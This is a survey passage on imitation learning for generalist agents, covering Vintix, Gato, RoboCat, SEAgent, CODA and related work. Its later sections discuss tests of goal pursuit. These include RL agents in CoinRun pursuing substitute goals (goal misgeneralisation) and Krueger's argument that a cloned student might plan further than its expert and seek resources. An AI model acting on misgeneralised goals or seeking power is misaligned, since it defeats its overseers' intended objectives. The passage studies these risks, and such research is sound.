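Vintix also worked under some conditions it had not trained on. When gravity was 10% stronger or weaker, or the simulated bodies moved through a thicker medium, it came close to expert level but took more episodes to get there. On industrial problems with settings outside the training range, its final scores were slightly lower. These changes are modest, and a fixed policy might have handled some of them too.

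Vintix mostly failed on new tasks. Polubarov and colleagues give one success and one failure as examples from each of two domains. With the robot arm, Vintix reached 47% of expert level at unlocking a door but did no better than random play at picking an object from a bin. With the two hands, it reached 31% at opening a door inward but did worse than random at handling a kettle. Retrieve and Play had scored between 53% and 86% on the same door-unlocking task, but it had 25 or more demonstrations and Vintix had none. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that Vintix can't yet handle significantly new tasks, and note that earlier successes with Algorithm Distillation involved many more training tasks.

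### Vintix II

The successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), changes what the network predicts by using a method called the Decision Pretrained Transformer. The network receives the current observation and a shuffled collection of earlier timesteps, many of them from noisy play, and is always trained to predict the action the expert would take now. Because the earlier timesteps are out of order, the network can't do well by continuing a noise schedule and has to use the timesteps to identify the task.

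The network also generates its actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a plausible action. This lets it pick one of two plausible actions, where JAT would average them. Polubarov and colleagues found that its proposed actions varied widely when it had no examples and narrowed as they supplied up to 500 timesteps. This would be expected if the agent samples actions according to how likely they are to be right.

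Vintix II has 928 million parameters and trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, which now include driving and the heating and cooling of buildings. On 46 held-out tasks, given up to 2,500 timesteps of expert demonstrations, it reached an interquartile mean of 102% of expert level in driving, 100% and 92% in two other domains, and 78% in a fourth.

Vintix II also scored 8.2% higher than REGENT on the five held-out Meta-World tasks, where both had the equivalent of 25 demonstrations. In earlier tests with the same number, REGENT had averaged 61% on these tasks and Retrieve and Play 46%. Vintix II therefore probably beats simple copying there, but Polubarov and colleagues didn't include Retrieve and Play in their comparison. They also kept the goal in the same position across episodes, whereas it had varied in REGENT's tests. This could make a demonstration more useful, but it also meant Vintix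 II saw far fewer goal positions in training.

In eight of the ten domains, Vintix II did about as well with an empty context as with demonstrations. This may be because many of the tasks in these domains are close to the training tasks. The held-out MuJoCo tasks, for example, use the same bodies as in training but with altered physical parameters. Vintix II did worse with an empty context than with demonstrations in Meta-World and the pair of simulated hands, where the held-out tasks require different movements from the training tasks.

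Polubarov and colleagues similarly conclude that such models are good at exploiting what is in their context but limited in their ability to explore for something better. Vintix II also has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same sensors and motors, so it can't be used in a domain with a new format.

### Predicting the world and planning in it

A student can also handle a new task by predicting the effects of its actions. In *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*, Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built on Gato's design but trained the network to predict observations and rewards as well as actions. With the same weights, the network can predict an expert's action from the current observation, as Gato does, or predict what happens next from an observation and a proposed action.

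A simple planner uses the second kind of prediction. It generates many random sequences of actions, and the network predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from each. The planner picks the sequence with the highest total predicted reward, carries out only its first action, and starts again from the new observation. If one sequence has predicted rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and another has 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the planner takes the first action of the first sequence because its total is higher (1.4 against 1.1), even though its first predicted reward is lower.

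Schubert and colleagues tested the network both with a planner and as a cloned policy that chose actions directly. The simulated bodies were made of randomly connected segments, with between 4 and 20 movable joints, and the goal was always to move forward at one metre per second. The network trained on expert recordings from up to 10,000 bodies and was then tested on ten new ones without further training. The larger version, with 362 million parameters, reached about half of the best possible return with the planner. The same weights showed no significant ability to control the new bodies when used as a cloned policy, even though the policy started each episode with a record of optimal behaviour on the new body in its context, which the planner did not have.

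A network of the same design that cloned the expert for a single body reached about 80% of the best return, so poor recordings or too small a network would not explain this. Schubert and colleagues suggest that how to move well varies more between bodies than the underlying physics does. Some bodies do best by walking like a centipede and others by rolling, so a small change in shape can require a completely different policy. They also think random proposals help keep the agent from getting stuck repeating a mistake.

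The planner has an advantage over a cloned policy because it compares many options by their predicted reward before each move, so the result shows the benefit of prediction and search together. The search is slow. In one experiment, the planner considered 128 sequences of 100 steps each, or 12,800 predicted steps, to choose a single action. With complicated bodies, one decision could take tens of seconds, far too long for a real robot.

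The number and variety of training bodies also mattered. Schubert and colleagues trained a network on 80 dissimilar environments, but it failed at balancing a pole on a cart without further training. After fine-tuning, it made predictions about as useful as those of a network trained from scratch, using between a hundredth and a thousandth as much cart-and-pole data.

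## Robots and computer-use agents built from specialist experts

Gato controlled a physical robot arm about as well as a policy trained only to stack blocks. Reed and colleagues had Gato stack red blocks on blue ones, with 200 attempts for each of five sets of unfamiliar shapes. They compared it with a single-task policy from the 2021 study *Beyond Pick-and-Place* that had been trained to imitate successful stacks. On one set, Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts and the single-task policy in 23%. Their success rates were 66.5% and 66% on another set, and 50.5% and 39.3% on a third.

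With 200 attempts, chance alone typically moves a success rate near 50% by about 3.5 points. Two of these results are therefore ties, and the third is probably a real lead for Gato. Training on hundreds of other tasks did no visible harm here, whereas on Atari it seems to have lowered Gato's scores a lot. But the result doesn't show that the other tasks helped, and in simulation, a smaller Gato pretrained only on stacking adapted to new shapes better than one pretrained on all the tasks.

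### RoboCat and its own recordings

RoboCat, DeepMind's 2023 agent for robot arms, has a transformer of the same size as Gato's but uses all of it for handling objects. Bousmalis and colleagues trained it on 240 tasks and fine-tuned copies of it on 13 more, which gives the total of 253 tasks that they report. Their count is generous. Lifting an apple and lifting a gear are two tasks, and stacking the same blocks with a different arm is another. They tested RoboCat on 141 of the training tasks, usually with 100 attempts each, and these are its average success rates:

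| Task | Simulated arms | Physical arms |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 80% and 82% on two types of arm | 80% red on blue, 45% blue on green |
| Building towers | 60% | 23% |
| Building pyramids | 65% | 17% (upside-down pyramid) |
| Lifting gears | 88% | 94% |
| Fitting gears onto pegs | 75% | 77% |
| Taking gears off pegs | no such task | 97% |
| Lifting fruit or vegetables | no such task | 54% |

On the 13 fine-tuning tasks, copies of RoboCat trained on 1,000 demonstrations had success rates from 13% for fitting wooden shapes into a toddler's shape sorter to 86% for lifting a gear with a three-fingered hand that RoboCat had never controlled before.

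Reinforcement-learned experts supplied only some of the training data, mainly in simulation. On the physical arms, people made most of the expert recordings by steering the robot by remote control, although trained agents recorded at least some of the red-on-blue stacks. The rest of the training data came from RoboCat itself. Bousmalis and colleagues describe the trained agents' movements as fairly smooth and efficient, while the human recordings often include pauses. RoboCat's own recordings resemble the human ones because the copies of RoboCat that made them had learned from people.

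DeepMind trained RoboCat in a cycle. People first recorded between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and DeepMind trained a copy of an earlier RoboCat on them. The copy then attempted the task many times on a physical arm, with its weights fixed. A separate network, trained on episodes labelled by people, used the camera images to classify each attempt as a success or failure. Some tasks undo others, so the robot could fit a gear onto a peg and then switch to taking it off, without anyone resetting the scene. DeepMind then added all the new recordings to the old data and trained a new generalist.

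This cycle still trains the network with a plain cloning loss, but judgements of success affect what it learns, because only successful attempts can use another episode's final image as their goal. Bousmalis and colleagues therefore say that the cycle partially implements a reinforcement-learning loop, except that people start and stop it and the network doesn't learn while it acts. They completed one round of the cycle.

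An experiment with a 364-million-parameter version tested whether the self-made recordings helped. One network trained on human demonstrations of four new tasks, and another trained on the same demonstrations plus recordings that fine-tuned copies had made of those tasks. The extra recordings improved performance on all four tasks. This is good evidence that an agent can supplement a small number of human demonstrations with its own recordings, though the experiment did not compare them with an equal number of extra human demonstrations.

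Merging the new skills into the generalist could also weaken them. A fine-tuned copy of a RoboCat version trained on less data stacked blue on green in 88% of attempts, but the final generalist did so in only 45%. Bousmalis and colleagues report that the generalist matched or beat the copies that generated its data in most cases, so this task may be an exception. The four lowest scores on physical arms in the table are all for tasks that RoboCat learned through the cycle. Some of these tasks are hard even for people steering the arm, who completed the upside-down pyramid only 52% of the time.

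RoboCat's results also bear on whether training on many tasks makes an agent worse at each one. Bousmalis and colleagues found that the full RoboCat outperformed a version trained only on a limited set of building tasks, when both were tested on those tasks. The extra tasks helped, perhaps because they all involved robot arms and objects, whereas Gato's training mixed robot arms, Atari and text. The full-size RoboCat was also better at building towers than single-task policies built on pretrained image networks, while the 364-million-parameter version was worse than them. This fits the suggestion that Gato lacked the capacity for its harder tasks.

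On physical stacking with shapes from the training data, breadth made little difference on average. RoboCat succeeded 80% of the time, the cloned single-task policies 79% and an earlier version of Gato 78%. The differences were much larger on some individual sets of blocks. RoboCat beat Gato 87% to 58% on one set and lost 68% to 96% on another.

### Is a trained specialist a better teacher than a person?

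Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reinforcement-learned specialists with human demonstrators as teachers in *RLDG*. They trained the specialists on a physical arm, recorded them, and used behaviour cloning to fine-tune two existing generalist robot models, OpenVLA and Octo, on the recordings. They also fine-tuned both models on an equal number of successful human demonstrations of the same tasks. The tasks included plugging in USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors, fitting a part into a board with 1.5 mm of tolerance, and putting an object in a bowl.

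Each specialist started from 20 human demonstrations and practised for one to three hours, with a person sometimes stepping in, until it succeeded in every attempt. Its reward came from a network that detected success. The specialists received a camera image and the arm's position, speed and contact forces, while the generalists trained to copy them received only the camera image.

Both generalists did better with the specialists' recordings on every task where they succeeded at all. OpenVLA's success rate was 33% higher at fitting the part into the board and 23% higher at plugging in connectors. It put an object in the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 16, a difference that could easily be luck. For a longer task, in which the robot had to pick up the part before fitting it, Xu and colleagues used human demonstrations of the pick-up and a specialist's recordings of the fitting. OpenVLA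 succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 when all its data came from people, a gap that is unlikely to be chance.

OpenVLA also needed less data from specialists than from humans. It reached 100% success on the VGA connector with 45 specialist recordings, compared with 300 human demonstrations. On a USB-C connector it had never trained on, it reached 100% after training on 150 specialist recordings of other connectors, but only 90% after training on 900 human demonstrations. These figures leave out the hours of practice and the human help that went into each specialist, so they don't measure the total effort each approach required.

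Specialist recordings may be better than human demonstrations because the specialist chooses better actions or because it visits a more useful range of situations. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues replaced each action in the human demonstrations of the fitting task with one the specialist would have taken in the same situation. With 25, 50 or 75 demonstrations, this improved the success rate by more than 50% over the original human data and closed most of the gap to the specialist's own recordings. Better actions therefore account for most of the benefit on this task, and the range of situations accounts for the rest.

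The recorded actions suggest why. Near one position where the arm still had to move sideways to reach the hole, the human actions were mostly small and only slightly favoured the right direction, whereas most of the specialist's actions moved firmly towards the hole. A network that clones the human data learns the same small, weakly directed movements. Students trained on human data often pressed the part against the board and stayed stuck there. However, the experiment covers only one task and didn't test the opposite mixture, with human actions in the situations the specialist visited. Those situations might differ in value when the actions are worse.

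A specialist can also pass on habits that work only when executed very precisely. The specialist's reward favoured speed, so it let go of an object as soon as the object cleared the edge of the bowl. The fine-tuned models copied the early release but timed it less precisely, and the object sometimes bounced out.

Human demonstrations sometimes work better than recordings from a trained agent. When Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned a limited version of RoboCat on a new stacking task, 100 human demonstrations gave a success rate of 82%, compared with 63% for 100 recordings from a trained agent. With 500 of each, the success rates were 88% and 84%. Xu and colleagues may have got a different result because their specialists had practised on the physical arm until they stopped failing, on tasks where people find it hard to steer precisely enough.

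In new conditions, the students of Xu and colleagues could beat their teachers:

| Test | Specialist | OpenVLA | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object and table surface, bowl task | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Four new connectors | 49 of 80 (best of three specialists) | 73 of 80 | 50 of 80 |

The specialist for the bowl task had succeeded in all 20 attempts under the original conditions, but it almost always failed when the object and background changed. OpenVLA had two advantages over the specialists. It had already trained on 970,000 robot recordings, and it learned from three connectors while each specialist practised on one. Xu and colleagues did not train a specialist on all three, so the contribution of each advantage is unclear. Octo was also pretrained and learned from the same three connectors, but it only matched the best specialist.

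### Too many specialists for DAgger

*AdaDexTrack* (Adalibieke, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the recipe to a robot arm and hand with 22 joints in total. A program turns a text instruction into a motion for a hand and an object, such as picking up a hammer and turning it over. The robot then has to follow this motion, which is often slightly wrong because the generator is imperfect and a robot's hand is not shaped like a person's.

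Adalibieke and colleagues trained a separate specialist with PPO for each annotated motion and its paraphrased variants. They then trained one network to clone the specialists' successful runs. This network received the same observations as the specialists, so it had all the information they acted on.

They considered DAgger, which had worked in earlier projects with few specialists. With so many specialists, they judged that its repeated rounds of corrections would take too much time and computation, so they settled for fixed recordings.

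The cloned network followed motions accurately for a short time but drifted off course over longer ones, as the theory of compounding errors predicts for a student without corrections. Adalibieke and colleagues dealt with this by training another network, the modulator, to adjust what the clone receives and does. The modulator learns by reinforcement learning, and one of its adjustments changes the target positions for 1, 2, 4 and 12 steps ahead:

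new target = original target + λ · correction,

where λ keeps the change small. Suppose that an object has slipped a centimetre below its planned path. The modulator can shift the next few targets so that the clone, which is good at short movements, brings the object back gradually instead of lunging after the original plan. The modulator can also alter the clone's internal description of the object's shape, which shifts its behaviour from one specialist's style towards another's, and it can make small corrections to the joint positions.

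With the modulator, the system followed new motions and handled new objects better than earlier methods, and it clearly outperformed the clone alone when controlling a physical hand. The project did not need expert corrections during cloning, but it needed reward-based training afterwards to repair the drift. The results don't show whether DAgger would have repaired the drift as well.

### Practising many robot tasks at once

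Engineers can also skip the specialists and let a generalist practise many tasks itself. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella et al., 2026) compares ways of learning from this practice. The researchers started with a pretrained generalist that sometimes succeeded. In each round, it attempted every training task several times with its weights fixed, and they pooled the results from all tasks for the next update. They then tested it on the training tasks and on tasks it hadn't practised.

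The simplest method cloned only the generalist's own successful attempts. Two others, Best-of-N and OGPO, trained a critic to estimate the value of each action, as PAC does. In Best-of-N, the generalist proposes N actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimated value. The generalist's weights never change. OGPO instead uses the critic to train the generalist, making it more likely to propose high-value actions.

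When the training tasks were varied enough, all three methods improved performance on new tasks to some extent, but the two with a critic improved it much more. OGPO did clearly better than Best-of-N. The gains extended to new scenes and new types of object. The number of training tasks mattered, and so did their variety, especially in the strategies they required. Practising many versions of one movement is presumably less useful because a critic can then do well without learning what makes other movements succeed.

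This result seems to conflict with the Procgen experiments of Mediratta and colleagues, where plain cloning handled new levels better than offline reinforcement learning. This could be because the Procgen agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, mostly of good play, whereas the critics of Korniak and colleagues received new successes and failures from the current policy in every round. The robot result agrees better with the GEA experiments, in which cloning the student's own successes made the student worse and online practice improved it.

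### SEAgent: five software specialists and a generalist

Computer-use agents read screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a specialist for each of five programs: the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, and the LibreOffice programs Impress and Writer. Each specialist started from UI-TARS, an existing agent with 7 billion parameters. One language model generated practice tasks of growing difficulty, and another, the judge, used screenshots of each attempt to mark which steps were right.

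The specialists' reinforcement learning was itself close to imitation. For a step that the judge had approved, the agent proposed several actions. Each earned 1 point if it was of the same type as the approved action, such as a click, and up to 1 more for matching its details, such as the position on the screen. Training then compared each reward with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

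If four proposals earn 2, 1, 1 and 0 points, their values of A are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Because the agent writes out its reasoning before each action, training also strengthens the reasoning that led to a good match. A separate term in the loss pushes the agent away from steps the judge marked as mistakes.

To build the generalist, Sun and colleagues collected 3,500 successful trajectories from the specialists, together with the written reasoning, and trained a new copy of UI-TARS to reproduce them. They then gave this copy further reinforcement learning on all five programs. These are average success rates on tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, where people reach 74.5%:

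| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS before training | 11.3% |
| Five specialists, each on its own program | 32.2% |
| One agent, reinforcement learning on all five programs | 30.6% |
| One agent, supervised training only | 27.9% |
| One agent, supervised training and then reinforcement learning | 34.5% |

The final generalist beat its specialists on all five programs, but not through imitation alone. The agent with only supervised training appears to be the generalist before its last training stage. If so, merging the specialists lowered performance by 4.3 points, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised it by 6.6. The specialists' progress had levelled off after three rounds of training, so training them for longer might not have produced the same gain. Practice on several programs, or a better starting point from the merged data, may also have helped.

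The lead over the specialists is also small. On VS Code the score rose from 37.7% to 40.5%. The published percentages imply 23 test tasks for that program, and Sun and colleagues averaged three runs, so the difference is two successes in 69 attempts.

The training data probably included failed attempts. The invented practice tasks had no built-in test of success, so the judge decided which attempts counted as successes. In a check on professional and office programs, 69.3% of the attempts it approved had succeeded. If the same share held for the 3,500 trajectories, more than 1,000 of them would be failures. The true number may be lower, because a judge makes fewer false approvals when the agents it evaluates succeed more often.

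The quality of this filter mattered in an experiment on VS Code. Behavioral cloning on attempts approved by a weaker judge lowered the success rate from 13.0% to 10.1%. With the better judge, cloning raised it to 23.2%, and reinforcement learning without the penalty for mistakes raised it to 34.8%.

### CODA: a generalist made by supervised training alone

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a later project with the same first author, merged specialists without a final round of reinforcement learning. In CODA, a planner with 32 billion parameters writes the next step, and an executor with 7 billion turns it into a click or a keystroke. Sun and colleagues trained only the planner. They first trained a specialist planner for each of four scientific programs, which cover algebra, biochemistry, maps and astronomy. They then trained a fresh copy of the original planner on about 770 trajectories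 from the specialists.

The merged planner beat the specialists on every program:

| Program | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Biochemistry | 26.3% | 32.2% |
| Maps | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Astronomy | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 21.0% |

Each score averages eight attempts per task, roughly 1,000 attempts in all, so luck within the test is a less likely explanation for the gain than it is for SEAgent. Extra reinforcement learning doesn't explain the gain either, because there was none.

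Data selection is a strong candidate for explaining why the generalist outperformed the specialists. A specialist that succeeds in one attempt out of seven still produces some good trajectories, and the generalist trained only on those the judge had approved. A student trained on winning games can beat the players who produced them for the same reason. CODA's filter was stricter than SEAgent's because it queried the judge four times and kept a trajectory only if every verdict was positive. It also rejected attempts with redundant steps. Even so, only 69.5% of the scientific-software attempts approved by the best version of the judge had actually succeeded, so this training set may also have contained many failures.

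Sun and colleagues instead credit the generalist's better reasoning and broader knowledge of the four programs. They point out that it solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 32.1% for the specialists. The generalist may have learned to solve new tasks, but greater reliability could also explain the increase. An agent that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight, and raising its success rate to 10% raises that chance to 57%.

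A fairer comparison would retrain each specialist on its own approved trajectories, starting from the same original planner. This would show whether filtering alone explains the generalist's gain or whether the generalist also learned from the other programs. Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison, so CODA shows that a generalist can outscore the specialists it learned from, but not that combining their trajectories was the reason.

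## Tests of whether the student pursues goals

A generalist that outscores its specialists, as CODA's did, may only be repeating movements that worked in the recordings. To count as pursuing a goal, it must keep bringing about an outcome when those movements would no longer work. If a robot still puts a block in a bowl after someone repaints the table, that is weak evidence of a goal, because the same movements still work. Adjusting when someone moves the bowl to a place it never occupied in the recordings is much stronger evidence.

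### Measuring goal pursuit from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in describing a system in terms of goals when this helps us predict what it does. Two formal measures build on his idea.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that maps its inputs directly to outputs, and an agent picks actions that serve a goal. If both explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a recorded path τ came from an agent:

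P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / (P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)).

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on its last move and what is in the square ahead, which gives 24 situations, each with one habitual move. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it. Both can make random errors. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number in a row marks the better explanation.

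| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path the difference is 6.85, so the agent explanation is about 940 (e^6.85) times as probable. The clumsy path to a balloon also suggests an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

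The result depends on which explanations the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation scored 64.5, where lower is better, compared with 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal and 30.3 for an agent that can change goals on the way.

This measure does not depend on how the system works inside. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well by only reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of its play than a list of its weights.

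MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a given goal U, they consider model agents at every level of success, each acting as randomly as its level of success allows. The score is how much better the best-fitting model agent predicts the real system's actions than random guessing does:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

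Here π is the policy being tested, π_β is the model agent, |A| is the number of available actions, and β sets how strongly the model agent favours actions that serve U. E_π is an average over the situations that π itself leads to.

Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and runs towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting model agent has β = log 2, which makes it also run towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its predictions have an average log probability of 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, and a mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because always avoiding the cheese is just as unlikely to happen by accident.

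Policies are less likely to get a high goal-directedness score when the goal is easy to reach. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the best policy for each version. The best policy's score fell as the goal grew, because more policies reach a large goal without aiming for it.

The choice of goal matters even more, because any policy that never varies its actions gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. A cloned student could therefore look perfectly goal-directed towards "doing what the expert did". Researchers have to test for goals defined by outcomes, such as reaching a coin, to learn anything about the student.

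### Why the test needs unfamiliar situations

If a student gives every action the same probability as its expert does in every situation the expert visits, the two produce the same trajectories equally often. They therefore get identical results on both measures, even if the student is a lookup table. Retrieve and Play, the program that copies the nearest recorded action, would get a high MEG score on any difficult task it completed reliably.

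Scores on familiar situations therefore cannot show whether the student pursues a goal or only reproduces the expert's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit of MEG and suggest that deliberately changing the situation might distinguish true goals from those that only happen to fit the usual behaviour. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different places. A student that drifts from the expert's path could score badly for this reason alone.

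Unfamiliar situations bring a difficulty of their own, because a student that fails in one may lack the skill to cope with it or may be competently pursuing something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the agents-and-devices comparison to tell these apart. They constructed four kinds of path through a small maze and calculated how probable it was that each came from an agent:

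| Path | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the familiar maze | 99.99% |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck after starting from a new position | 6.7% |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 99.99% |

The method classifies a path to the wrong place as goal-directed and getting stuck as a failure of skill, but it was tested in a toy maze with a short list of possible goals. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible list of candidate goals is hard to write down. MacDermott and colleagues also ran only small experiments, and neither group tested a generalist student.

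### Does copying a planner produce a planner?

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues in the online essay *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that the student might pursue goals. Training tends to favour simple solutions. If an expert chooses its actions by planning, the simplest way to predict them may be to plan too, so a flexible student trained to copy the expert should learn something close to the expert's planning process.

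The student is unlikely to recover that process exactly, which worries Krueger. If a person plans only a few steps ahead, a student copying them could still learn to plan much further, because a planner without that limit may be simpler to represent. The student might then seek things that help with almost any long-term aim, such as resources, even though the person never did.

Whether planning is the simplest solution depends on how varied the recordings are. In a 9 by 9 grid where the goal never moves, a student can memorise one move for each of the 80 other squares. If the goal can be anywhere, the student would have to memorise 81 × 80 = 6,480 moves, and a rule for finding a route to any goal may be simpler. The same training loss can therefore favour memorised moves on one set of recordings and something like planning on another.

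The essay lists reasons the danger may not arise. Small mistakes in copying might be harmless, engineers could choose networks that are bad at planning, and an expert may rely on information the student doesn't have. The last reason applies to BabyAI's scripted bot, the clearest planner among Gato's experts. Most of the other experts are networks that choose each action without an explicit search, so there may be no planning process to copy unless those networks learned one internally.

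A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay expected imitation to cause subtler problems than a student misreading how a person makes decisions and starting to seek power. Krueger was also very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

The opposite view is that cloning produces habits that fail outside the data. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, a 2025 paper, addresses the problem that cloned agents often cannot recover from their mistakes. Its method also uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the world responds and a model of reward, so that the agent can search for actions that lead back to the expert's outcome. These models would be less necessary if cloning reliably produced planners by itself.

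In *Gato's Generalisation* (May 2022), Oliver Sourbut applied a similar view to Gato. He did not expect its abilities to come from any general "strategic, agentic, or planning core". He guessed that the early layers identify the input's domain and task, and that the network then mostly routes each task to its own memorised behaviour. He considered Gato no more general than the collection of experts it was distilled from. Sourbut was playing devil's advocate, and he labelled the routing idea as speculation.

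In the discussion of *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*, a machine-learning practitioner compared Gato to a cloud drive full of trained models. On this view, prompting Gato is like picking a file, and a person still has to fine-tune something for a new task. Another participant replied that the comparison fails if Gato transfers skills between tasks, because separate files can't do that. The practitioner agreed that a bigger model might transfer skills, but saw little sign of it in Gato's results.

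The cloud-drive comparison is a good objection to calling Gato a general agent, but it doesn't show whether Gato pursues goals. If Gato were only a store of separate experts that pursue goals, it would still pursue a goal whenever it ran one of them. Conversely, a network could share a great deal between tasks and still only reproduce movements.

### An expert with the wrong goal

A student can also copy an expert that was not pursuing the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the player runs past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns reward. In the usual levels, the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall.

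Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, mostly ignoring the coin. They had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The agents weren't completely indifferent to the coin, since they missed it somewhat less often than agents would miss an invisible one.

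The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether "reach the end" meant "move right" or "go to the wall". The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

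In other games, agents pursued different substitute goals. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. One that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewards opening chests, agents trained where keys were scarce later collected far more keys than they could use.

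More varied training levels reduce the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then went for coins wherever they appeared. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE, first trained only with the coin on the right, learned to go for it elsewhere after further practice on altered levels that gave it no reward information.

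Langosco and colleagues tested reward-trained experts but did not clone them, so their results leave open whether a student would inherit the mistake. The question applies to Gato because CoinRun is one of the 16 Procgen games it learned. Unless DeepMind changed the standard levels, every successful recording shows the player moving right and reaching a coin at the end of the level.

On such levels, an expert that pursues the coin and an expert that only moves right can produce the same recordings. The cloning loss can't distinguish between them, so a student could learn to move right from an expert that would have pursued the coin anywhere. It could also, in principle, learn to pursue the coin from an expert that ignored it, though moving right is probably easier to learn. An expert with the intended goal is therefore not enough. The recordings also have to include levels where pursuing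 that goal requires different actions than moving right does.

To test for inheritance, researchers would have to move the coin for both the expert and the student:

| Expert | Student | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | Gets the coin | The recordings conveyed the expert's goal, or the student found it easier to learn |
| Gets the coin | Runs to the end | The recordings left the goal ambiguous |
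| Runs to the end | Runs to the end | The student inherited the mistake or made it independently |
| Runs to the end | Gets the coin | The student learned the intended goal from ambiguous recordings |
| Either | Gets stuck or dies | The student's skills did not carry over, so its goal is unclear |

Training several students on recordings with different shares of levels where the coin is placed randomly would help with the third row. If students of a move-right expert still ignored the coin after training on many such levels, they would have learned this from the expert, whose actions there show it passing the coin.

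### Students that follow the wrong cue

In CoinRun, the expert can mistake one outcome for another. A cloned student can also mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause, a form of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a student that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The student can predict braking very well from the light, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking.

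De Haan and colleagues created this problem in Atari games by printing the expert's previous action as a small number on each frame. They trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, one with the number and one without it. Both predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted them better but scored fewer points. In two other Atari games and two non-Atari control tasks, students given extra information also did worse, either needing many more demonstrations to match students without it or never matching them at all.

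If an expert holds each button for ten frames on average, repeating the previous button matches the expert's choice about 90% of the time, but a student that always repeats its previous button never changes direction to meet the ball.

The printed number is artificial, but ordinary driving data contain similar cues. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where a student given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than a student without it, but the student without it drove almost twice as far and had about half as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repeating the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion in students that receive a history of observations. Gato and JAT receive such a history, along with their own past actions.

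De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to split each observation into separate features and train one network to act on any subset of them, with the rest hidden. They then let the network play with different subsets and used its total reward in each episode to work out which features mattered. Within tens of episodes on the two simpler control tasks, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. They could not have identified the right subset from the recordings alone, because the misleading number predicted the expert's actions so well there.

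Later methods try to avoid needing the student to play. *Fighting Copycat Agents* describes one that trains entirely on recordings, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where human players looked to steer the student towards relevant parts of the image. Researchers were still developing such methods in 2025, which suggests that causal confusion remains a practical problem for cloned agents.

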